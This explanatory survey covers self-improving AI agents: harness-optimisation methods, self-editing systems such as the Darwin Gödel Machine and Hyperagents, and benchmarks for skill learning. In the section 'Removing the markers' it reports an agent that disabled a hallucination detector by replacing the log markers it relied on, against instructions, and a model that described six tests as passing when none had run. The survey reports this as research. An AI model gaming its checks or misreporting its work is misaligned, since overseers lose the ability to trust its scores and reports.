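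Before a proposed edit is tested, a critic model rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. For the invoice agent, the critic would reject a rule about one supplier in the training tasks but could accept a general rule about credit notes.

Scores also vary by chance, so RRSI first runs the original harness repeatedly to measure this variation, *δ*. A candidate can't replace the current harness if its score is more than *δ* below the best so far. If it improves on the current harness by more than *δ*, its extra cost must satisfy

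*ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS*

where *ΔC* is the relative increase in tokens and *ΔS* is the gain in score. With *β₀* = 0.05 and *β₁* = 0.02 per point, for example, a five-point gain would justify up to 15% more tokens.

Finally, RRSI tracks which parts of the harness have recently produced gains. It lists the unproductive ones for the proposer to delete, so old additions don't accumulate.

The largest gain on tasks used in the search was 14.1 points, from 64.6 to 78.7, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The harness that achieved this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 2.2 points. The largest gain on a benchmark outside the search was 4.7 points, on JobBench with Opus 4.8. The paper's abstract gives maximums of 6.0 and 4.3 points, which are lower than those in its detailed results.

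Removing all the restrictions raised the score on the LAB search tasks from 90.5 to 92.8 but lowered the average on the three other benchmarks from 43.6 to 40.3. It also increased token use from 2.42 million to 3.80 million per attempt. The original harness used 1.56 million, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from this extra computation. They don't compare RRSI with repeated attempts by the original harness given the same amount of computation.

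## What happens when an agent rewrites its own code?

Meta-Harness and RRSI use one program to improve another. But a coding agent is also a program, so it can edit its own source code. If an edit makes it a better programmer, its next edit may be better too.

### From proof to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version of this idea in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that contains a formal description of itself, its surroundings and the goal it should maximise. Part of it searches for proofs while it works, and it rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now will achieve more than continuing to look for a better rewrite. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the machine may also replace the proof search.

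No one can meet this requirement for a language-model agent. To prove that an extra step for credit notes would help the invoice agent, you would need a mathematical account of how the model will respond to the instruction and which invoices will arrive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool, which may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different setup, even though adding one seems obviously beneficial.

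Later systems therefore test each change instead of proving that it helps. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program, called the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one that scores highest. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and scores each new version by the quality of the solutions it produces for other problems. The improvers got better when the language model was GPT-4 but worse when it was GPT-3.5.

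In STOP, the improver and the solutions are separate programs. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison published in 2025, the agent that solves the coding tasks also edits its own codebase, and the best version so far makes the next edit. SICA's success rate rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. But as in prompt optimisation, always building on the best version can leave the search stuck.

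### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) avoids this by keeping an archive of agents, including mediocre ones. It starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement in the form of a software issue.
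3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on SWE-bench attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking agent *i* as a parent is proportional to

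*wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)*

where *αᵢ* is its success rate and *nᵢ* is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. Suppose the archive has an agent that scores 50% and has four working children, one that scores 40% and has none, and one that scores 20% and has one. The program picks them about 25%, 68% and 6% of the time, so the most likely parent isn't the best agent.

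Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had confirmed, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The benchmark has since lost much of its value.

Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. One agent added an option to view only selected lines of a file. A descendant replaced the command for overwriting files with one that changes a piece of text only if it occurs exactly once. Another edit made the agent try again if its solution was empty or changed only test files. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and SICA's rule would have abandoned them.

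The second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming tasks in six languages. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is probably more realistic. The SWE-bench figure has no such check, because it comes from the same tasks the search used to identify its best agents.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three versions with a part removed or changed.

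| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit could hold back every later one, and the agent made no progress on Polyglot. However, the full system also had more resources. Its SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the runs without an archive or without self-improving agents. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. About half of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so testing each of those on 60 tasks would have cost around $14,000. Polyglot was much cheaper, and three full runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

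### Do the edits work elsewhere?

The next table compares the original agent with the best one from each search, under conditions that the search didn't use.

| Search | New condition | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
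| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search kept much of its advantage with other models and tasks, so its improvements weren't specific to one set of problems. The agent from the Polyglot search gained only about one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot figures suggest that many of that agent's edits compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

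### Removing the markers

In a separate experiment, an agent raised its score by disabling the measurement. Zhang and colleagues were using the DGM to look for an agent design that would prevent Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool results. When its context was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as plain text. In one case, it described six tests as passing although it had run none.

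To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text written by the model, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received up to two points per task, one for showing no sign of invented calls and one for using tools in every call to the model.

One agent reached the maximum average score of 2.0 after two edits in its line of descent. Its parent had replaced the markers the detector relied on with a different record format, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer use the markers to find them. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging, then tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text.

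The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which cheated more when the code was visible. But the detector relied on markers that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could defeat it without seeing its code. Protecting an evaluator from self-edits therefore also means protecting the records it reads.

The main experiments carried a similar risk, because o1 received the hidden tests for each failed task when it proposed an improvement. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no hard-coded answers. The SWE-bench agent also made gains on Polyglot, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

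### Judging a parent by its descendants

The DGM's formula uses a parent's own score, but a good programmer can still make edits that lead nowhere. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from the observation that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. It evaluates each agent together with all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. The measure is called clade metaproductivity, and the program estimates it as

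*CMP(a) ≈ tasks passed by a and its descendants / tasks attempted by a and its descendants*

In this hypothetical tree, each agent has attempted 20 tasks:

```text
Original agent
├── A: 10 passed
│   ├── A1: 8 passed
│   └── A2: 6 passed
└── B: 8 passed
    ├── B1: 12 passed
    └── B2: 13 passed
```

A scored 50% and B scored 40%. But A's family passed 24 of 60 tasks (40%), while B's passed 33 of 60 (55%). If the choice were only between A and B, the DGM's formula would pick A 65% of the time, even though both of A's children did worse than A and both of B's did better than B.

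The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling instead of taking the highest family average, because an average from few tests is unreliable (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). It draws a random success rate for each agent from a distribution based on the family's passes and failures, then revises the agent with the highest draw. Fewer tests make the distribution wider, so a family with few tests still has a chance. In a choice between A and B, B would win about 95% of the time.

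Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of this measure could imitate the Gödel machine. In practice, a program can only estimate that value. A new agent has no descendants, so the program can judge it only by the agent's own score, and a family average can hide one excellent agent among many failures.

Other successors change what information the search gets from its tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents handled the same task, so that a useful behavior from one branch can spread to another. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent judges each solution before the full test and evolves along with the coding agents.

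### Editing the improver as well

The DGM's agents can't edit the instructions that tell o1 how to look for improvements. People wrote those instructions for coding agents, and the design assumes that a better coding agent will also be better at editing itself. That assumption fails for other work, because learning to write better poems, for example, doesn't make an agent better at changing its code.

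*Hyperagents* extends the DGM by letting the meta agent edit itself as well as the task agent. The meta agent can change its own instructions, give itself new tools or reorganise how it plans edits. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

One experiment combined paper review and robot training. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robot training, it had to write a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements as it learns. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table shows median scores on test tasks over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

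| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DGM designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did much better than the version with a fixed meta agent. It also did better than the adapted DGM without needing manual adaptation, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. In the robot test, its agents usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM's agents often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's.

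The original agent's zeros in paper review make the improvement look larger than it was. The agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, although its model may have been able to judge some of the papers. Part of the early gain came from fixing the format.

The researchers then tested whether what the meta agent had learned would help with a different task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They took hyperagents from the earlier runs, stopped the meta agent from changing, and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better grader.

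| Taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, it had written code to track scores across generations and store its conclusions in a memory. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but accepted only 25% of papers, while generation 64 was less accurate but more balanced, and it recommended combining the two approaches. Tracking scores and recording conclusions are useful for improving many kinds of agent.

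The grading experiment also started from agents that scored zero, and the original agent again failed to use the required format. The transferred meta agent may have had an advantage because it had dealt with this formatting problem before. That would still be a reusable skill, but much narrower than the ability to improve any agent.

### Self-edits with a stricter gate

In Self-Harness, a method that Hangfan Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, the agent may edit only specified parts of its harness, and each edit must pass a stricter test than in the DGM. The method groups failed attempts by cause, so that two tasks that both ran out of time belong together only if the agent's behaviour caused the problem in the same way. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The method accepts an edit only if

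*Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0*

where *Δ_in* is the change in passes on tasks whose failures the model has seen, and *Δ_ho* is the change on tasks hidden from it. An edit that gains five passes on one set and loses one on the other fails. If several edits pass, the method combines them.

The table shows success rates on 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model | Tasks the model learned from | Hidden tasks |
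|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

The edits addressed each model's weaknesses. MiniMax often explored without producing the required file, so its new harness included instructions to create a first version early and to reconsider its approach after 50 tool calls. Qwen once tried and failed several times to edit the file it was supposed to deliver, then deleted it. Its new harness included a reminder to create any missing file after a tool error.

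Hangfan Zhang and colleagues call the hidden tasks held-out, but they used those tasks to help decide which edits to keep, so the tasks aren't an independent final test. The percentages also imply that there were only 21 hidden tasks, with two attempts at each, so the gains amount to nine, six and six more successes out of 42 attempts. Results on other benchmarks varied widely. With GLM-5, success on hidden tasks rose from 41.1% to 77.8% in AppWorld but only from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

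*HarnessDev* (Wu et al., September 2026), a larger study, kept the final test tasks separate. Six models each built a complete harness from a minimal starting point and a few example tasks. The tests used 2,207 tasks from five benchmarks and counted the tokens each harness used, so that a model couldn't get full credit for accuracy achieved through unlimited computation. The new harnesses were well behind mature human-designed ones in coding and in search and research, but matched or beat the human-designed ones chosen for comparison in writing and machine-learning experiments. When the models then revised their own harnesses, the gains were unstable and carried over only partly to new tasks.

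### Does a better agent make better improvements?

As with the invoice agent's falling error rate, a rising score alone doesn't show that self-improvement is recursive. But a score that levels off doesn't rule recursion out. Suppose an agent's gain in each round depends on both its current score *s* and a ceiling *C* set by its model:

*Δs = 0.2 × s × (1 − s/C)*

If the agent's score can't exceed 60%, it gains 2.7 points when it starts at 20%, 3.0 when it starts at 30% and only 1.7 when it starts at 50%. In this example, a better agent is always a better improver, but the gains eventually shrink because there is less left to improve. A fair test of whether the improver has gotten better gives an early and a late version the same agent to work on and the same budget.

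The transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* comes closest to this test and gives the best evidence for recursion. The meta agent from earlier runs produced a much better grader than the original meta agent could in the same number of iterations. The DGM's evidence is weaker. In its full version, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. But the figure was also 32.5% when agents edited themselves without an archive, so self-editing alone doesn't explain the difference. The DGM's agents also depended on o1 for ideas, so the experiment mainly tested whether they got better at carrying out o1's suggestions.

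The evidence that improvements build on one another over longer periods is weaker. In one experiment, hyperagents ran for 200 iterations on mathematics grading and could edit their meta agents throughout. Those with experience from earlier runs reached 0.640, while those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experienced agents had an early lead, but the others nearly caught up by the end. *Hyperagents* states that its results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

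*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* argues that if the model and the agent's other resources are fixed, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate every later version of the agent. Self-editing therefore can't extend the set of problems that are solvable in principle with those resources. However, the theorem doesn't limit how much faster or more reliable an agent can become. *Raven* (2026), for example, reports that harness changes around an unchanged Qwen3.6-27B improved performance on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks tested, although the gain on the 26 SWE-bench tasks was inconclusive.

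A better harness and a better model can also reinforce each other. Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 did not improve the DGM's original agent, which went from 20.0% to 19.0%, but it raised the best agent from 50.0% to 59.5%. A model's ability to improve a harness may not grow at the same rate as its ability to use the improvements. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats the two as separate, and Wu and colleagues found that the gains from a revised harness depended strongly on which model ran it.

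The most direct way for an agent to get past a fixed model's limits would be to improve the model too. Zhang and colleagues suggested letting the DGM rewrite its model's training code, but left this for later work because training is expensive. The engineering is also difficult. *Φ-Bench* (2026) tested eight frontier models on 85 tasks from the software used to train and run language models, and the best scored 36.53%. All eight did worse on long projects across a whole codebase than on small, specialised pieces of code.

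## Do agents get better with experience, and how is that measured?

Most experiments on self-editing agents compare an early version with a late one. To find out whether an agent learns from experience, researchers also have to track how it handles each new kind of task and whether it can still do the old ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that a benchmark that scores every task separately measures how well an agent solves tasks but not how much it improves.

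### What a fair test needs

Suppose the invoice agent handles 70% of payments correctly in January and 85% in June. It may have learned from experience, but the June invoices may also have been easier, the developer may have switched to a better model, or the agent may have been lucky.

A fair test starts with an ordered series of tasks in which an agent can learn something from the earlier ones that helps with the later ones. StreamBench (Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a stream of questions, with feedback after each answer on whether it was right. LifelongAgentBench (2025) uses tasks that depend on one another, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Several of its tasks may need the same database or command-line operation, but a strong model may already know that operation. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) therefore uses six subject areas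 with hidden patterns that a model can't know from its training data.

The same agent must also attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold but without learning, so that gains from the scaffold aren't counted as learning. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, gained 15.4 points in total, but 5.2 of them came from adding the scaffold, before the agent had learned anything. For three other models, learning added two points or less, which could be due to chance.

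Both versions need the same amount of computation, including the calls that write and check skills, because extra attempts alone can raise a score. Researchers also need repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on 60% of 166 tasks, the standard error is

*√(0.6 × 0.4 / 166) = 3.8 percentage points*

so two runs of an unchanged agent can easily differ by several points. Finally, the test needs held-out tasks, or the agent may only have stored the answers.

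### Average accuracy and transfer

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) calculates its results from a grid that shows how well an agent does on each group of tasks at each stage. In this hypothetical grid, the invoice agent practises three kinds of work in turn, and every number is a success rate on held-out tasks.

| Tested | Invoices | Expense claims | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|---|
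| Before any practice | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| After practising invoices | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| After practising expense claims | 65 | 75 | 35 |
| After practising tax returns | 55 | 70 | 70 |

Let *Pₜ,ᵢ* be the score on group *i* after stage *t*, with *T* stages in total. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

*(55 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 65*

Backward transfer compares the last row with the score on each earlier group just after the agent had practised it:

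*BWT = Σᵢ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ (P_T,ᵢ − Pᵢ,ᵢ) / (T − 1) = [(55 − 70) + (70 − 75)] / 2 = −10*

The agent's average score has more than doubled from 30, but its scores on the two kinds of work it learned first have fallen by an average of 10 points.

Forward transfer has two meanings. David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who proposed these measures for neural networks in 2017, used it for the effect of earlier practice on a task that the network hadn't yet practised. In the grid, that is

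*[(40 − 30) + (35 − 20)] / 2 = 12.5*

Ke and colleagues use the same name for the effect of practising a group on held-out tasks from that group, which is

*[(75 − 40) + (70 − 35)] / 2 = 35*

A negative value is bad under either definition, but the sizes of values can't be compared across the two definitions. Ke and colleagues also weight the groups by their number of tasks.

### Skills from experts and skills from the model's own knowledge

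The first version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without curated skills, which people had written or selected in advance. The tasks involve expert work in fields such as healthcare, finance and software, and a program checks each result. The latest version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| | First version | Latest version |
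|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Success without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Success with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain, in points | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Change with self-generated skills, in points | −1.3 on average | −8.1 to −11.5 |

Every combination of model and harness in the latest version improved with curated skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The highest-scoring one, GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, so strong models benefit too. Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), which models already know well. In one task, agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from river data. Without a skill, they usually tried makeshift statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's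 standard method and the functions needed to apply it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time.

The average gain isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills were well above the average quality of public ones. Even with these advantages, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill prescribed a complicated method where a simpler one would have worked. The task set has also changed between versions, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from papers that used different versions. More generally, *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most evidence for skills comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right skill for the task.

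In the first version, the agent wrote the self-generated skills before it attempted the task. It had no trajectory or feedback to learn from, so the skills could contain only what the model already knew or could infer from the task. The result shows that writing down this knowledge first doesn't help on average. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that models can't reliably write the procedural knowledge they benefit from, but their experiment didn't test skills learned from practice.

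The latest version doesn't test that either. One session writes the skills and may inspect the task's files, but its instructions forbid it to solve the task. A fresh session then attempts the task. The drop of 8 to 11 points partly comes from this setup. In a sample of attempts, Li and colleagues found that many agents never opened the skills, and that writing them sometimes used up the time for the task.

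Some skills were also wrong. One for calculating an object's mass specified millimetres as the unit of a 3D scan, which made the answer wrong by a factor of at least a thousand. The organisers later changed the test to accept answers based on millimetres as well. In the clearest success, the skill listed the exact parts of an app that needed repair, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

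### Skills learned from practice

Other benchmarks let the agent practise or give it feedback before the final test. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks with 100 variants in total. A learning method writes skills for a task after seeing one variant, and a fixed agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts every variant. The agent's success rate was 10.17% without skills and 74.50% with skills written by people. The best learning method closed about 45% of that gap, which implies a success rate of about 39%.

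Whether practice improved skills depended on the kind of feedback. In one comparison, where the same model wrote all the skills, the agent succeeded on 30.33% of variants with skills written in a single pass, without practice. Success was lower, at 26.50%, when the model tried the task and revised the skills based on its own review. It was higher, at 34.00%, when a teacher that could see the human-written skills answered the model's questions after failed attempts. Further rounds of self-review tended to make skills drift, while outside feedback continued to help. Skills written without practice can still be useful, at least on tasks chosen because agents rarely solve them unaided.

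Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used separate tasks for practice and testing in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. Six models each attempted half the tasks in five areas, and five models turned the records of those attempts into skills. Each of the six then attempted the other half using the skills made from its own experience. Averaged over three runs, skills helped in 75% of the combinations of task model, skill-writing model and area, and did harm in 25%. In the household game ALFWorld, they did harm in 47%.

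The models that did best at a task weren't always the best at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 solved the most spreadsheet tasks without help, but the skills it wrote raised its own and other models' scores by an average of only 1.67 points. Skills written by the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised them by an average of 5.86 points. Skills based only on failures during practice did worst, although in ALFWorld a mixture with more failures than successes worked best.

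Splitting a task set in half gives a fairly mild test of transfer, because the two halves usually resemble each other. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, with 30 families of six tasks. An agent practises on three tasks in each family and may revise its skills after seeing the verifier's feedback. Its skill library then stays fixed for the other three, which place the same procedure within a broader request, offer a tempting shortcut or require several skills at once.

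In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with incomplete skills written with human help and revised them through practice. When it repeated the practice tasks with the final skill library, it succeeded on 51.1%, compared with 37.8% without skills. On the harder tasks, it succeeded on 38.9% with or without the skills. Results varied among the ten model configurations, but gains on practice tasks rarely carried over reliably to harder ones. Agents often did better with the original trajectories than with skills made from them, which suggests that the skills left out useful details.

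*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through a longer sequence of tasks. It has 166 tasks in 20 families, and the tasks within each family share a workflow and get harder. The agent starts each family without skills. After every task, it gets a description of its mistakes and may then add, revise or delete skills. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Tasks in which it used a skill | Success without learning | Success with learning | Change, in points |
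|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.78% | 62.65% | 71.08% | +8.43 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 32.53% | 28.31% | 34.94% | +6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.89% | 49.40% | 55.42% | +6.02 |
| GPT 5.4 | 81.33% | 33.13% | 36.75% | +3.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.87% | 55.42% | 56.02% | +0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.01% | 56.63% | 56.63% | 0.00 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 84.94% | 52.41% | 46.39% | −6.02 |

Across all 11 models, the average change was only +1.8 points. Opus 4.6 completed 14 more tasks and GPT 5.3 Codex completed 10 fewer. These percentages correspond to one attempt per task. If the two conditions were independent samples, the standard error of Opus's gain would be about five points, so even that gain, the largest of any model, needs to be replicated.

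Opus tended to keep one or two skills per task family and repair them, while some weaker models added a new skill after almost every task. A longer prompt doesn't explain Opus's gain from skills, because it succeeded on only 51.04% of tasks when Zhao and colleagues gave it the full history of its earlier attempts instead. In *SkillEvolBench*, by contrast, raw history usually worked better than written skills, so neither is always better.

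### Using a skill and profiting from it

Across the 11 models, the correlation between how often a model used skills and how much it improved is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. GPT 5.3 Codex used skills most often, and its performance fell the most. Kimi K2.5 used a skill in 111 tasks and completed one more task than before.

*SkillFlow* counts a skill as used if the agent reads or runs it. This count can include skills the agent reads but ignores, and skills it follows on tasks it would have solved anyway. A skill can also lead the agent to solve ten tasks it would have failed and fail ten it would have solved, which leaves the total number solved unchanged.

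*SkillLearnBench* reports a similar result in its comparison of four learning methods. Agents used 82.81% of the skills written by a structured method called Skill Creator, far more than with the other methods, but succeeded on only 16.67% of task variants, the lowest rate of the four. With human-written skills, agents used 87.67% of the skills and succeeded on 74.50% of task variants.

A model also has to be able to carry out the skills it uses. Huang and colleagues found that spreadsheet skills made GPT-5.4 calculate and check values more carefully, but some of the skills led the smaller Qwen3.5-9B into complicated procedures that it couldn't complete reliably.

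Reading a skill is a poor way to predict how useful it will be. GPT-5.4 compared 151 pairs of skills and picked the more useful one only 46.4% of the time. When their effects differed by at least five points, it was right just 15.8% of the time, so it usually preferred the skill that read better but worked worse. When Huang and colleagues told it to look for specific causes of failure, specific remedies and warnings about risky actions, its accuracy rose to 73.8%. That figure is probably optimistic, because they had derived these criteria from the same kind of pairs. Adding the criteria to the instructions for writing skills also improved results in all nine combinations tried, by an average of 1.55 points.

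### When new tools make old tasks harder

An agent can also get worse at old tasks even if it hasn't learned anything. Suppose the invoice agent reliably uses one of 20 tools to find a payment, and the developer adds 40 more. The old tool still works, but the agent may now choose a different one.

*EvoHarnessBench* tests agents by releasing tools, skills or specialist agents in stages. Each new task requires at least one item from the latest release, and the agent must also repeat its earlier tasks. The main comparisons use GPT-5 with fixed weights. In one setting, Ke and colleagues start a new agent without memories at every stage, so any drop in performance comes from the larger harness.

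The largest relative losses on earlier tasks were 5.3% when the number of tools grew, 4.0% when the number of skills grew and 34.7% when the number of specialist agents grew. The 34.7% loss comes from an environment where the system solved only about 4–5% of tasks, so it probably reflects a handful of failures. In business tasks with growing teams of specialists, the agent usually failed old tasks because it stopped calling specialists it needed, not because it called the new ones.

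Agents sometimes did better with more tools. On business tasks, agents with the whole collection succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 26.0% for agents that received only the tools listed as necessary for each task. The agents with the whole collection also used almost three times as many tokens.

In a second setting, agents could learn from practice tasks at each stage. Ke and colleagues took several methods from earlier papers and tested them on business tasks and on Agents' Last Exam, a varied collection of professional work. The table shows success rates with the full set of tools or skills.

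| Method | Tools: business | Tools: professional | Skills: business | Skills: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30.2% | 12.2% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| ReasoningBank | 36.9% | 11.1% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| GEPA | 31.9% | 11.1% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| Meta-Harness | 35.2% | 11.1% | 19.4% | 7.8% |

All three methods helped on business tasks, but none helped on the professional ones. The transfer measures also showed a trade-off that an average score alone would hide. As the number of tools grew in the professional tasks, GEPA helped the agent keep its earlier abilities, but practising at each stage reduced its success on that stage's new tasks by 28.5%.

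Other methods and tasks can give better results. *Evo-Harness* (2026) reports that its method improved Claude Opus 4.6's performance on all five benchmarks tested, although several competing methods of reusing experience did worse than no learning on some of them.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Much of the earlier evidence for self-improving agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real bugs in public Python projects and checks the fixes by running tests. The bugs and their fixes are on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training data. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

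Memorized solutions distort a self-improvement result less than a claim about a model's absolute ability, because the agent usually runs on the same model before and after it improves. But they can still exaggerate the gain. Suppose a model has memorized fixes for 30 of 100 bugs and can work out fixes for 20 of the other 70. The agent's original editing tool ruins half of each group of fixes, so it scores 15 + 10 = 25%. A better tool that ruins none raises the score to 50%, a gain of 25 points. On the 70 bugs without memorized fixes, success rises from 10/70 to 20/70, a gain of only about 14 points.

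Faulty tests limit how high any agent can score, and they can misdirect a search that uses the score to decide which agents to develop further. The search can favor edits that help an agent satisfy a test's quirks over edits that lead to correct but unexpected solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% and SICA's from 17% to 53% are therefore evidence that those agents got better at this benchmark, but not reliable estimates of improvement on unfamiliar software. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot are only partial evidence of broader improvement, because Polyglot's exercises are public too. A better estimate would come from running the original and improved agents several times, with the same model and budget, on bugs that programmers fixed after the model's training data ended.

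## Why do skill stores and self-written instructions degrade?

A skill that passed its test can still make the agent worse later. The library may fill up with similar skills, new skills may build on a faulty one, a working skill may go out of date, or a file of standing instructions may grow until it distracts the agent. These problems have different remedies, and some remedies can delete a skill the agent badly needs.

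### Too many similar skills

After two years, the invoice agent might have skills called "match payments", "reconcile supplier accounts" and "check bank transfers". It sees only their names and descriptions until it opens one, and all three descriptions could fit the same request.

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how this choice gets harder as a library grows. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received lists of 5 to 200 artificial skills and had to name the one that fitted a task. Both were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results:

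*accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)*

Here *N* is the number of skills, *α* is the accuracy with a small library, *κ* is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and *γ* controls how steeply accuracy falls. For GPT-4o mini, *κ* is 91.8 and *γ* is 1.72. With *α* at about 0.97, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200. These figures look more like a steady decline than the sudden transition Li describes.

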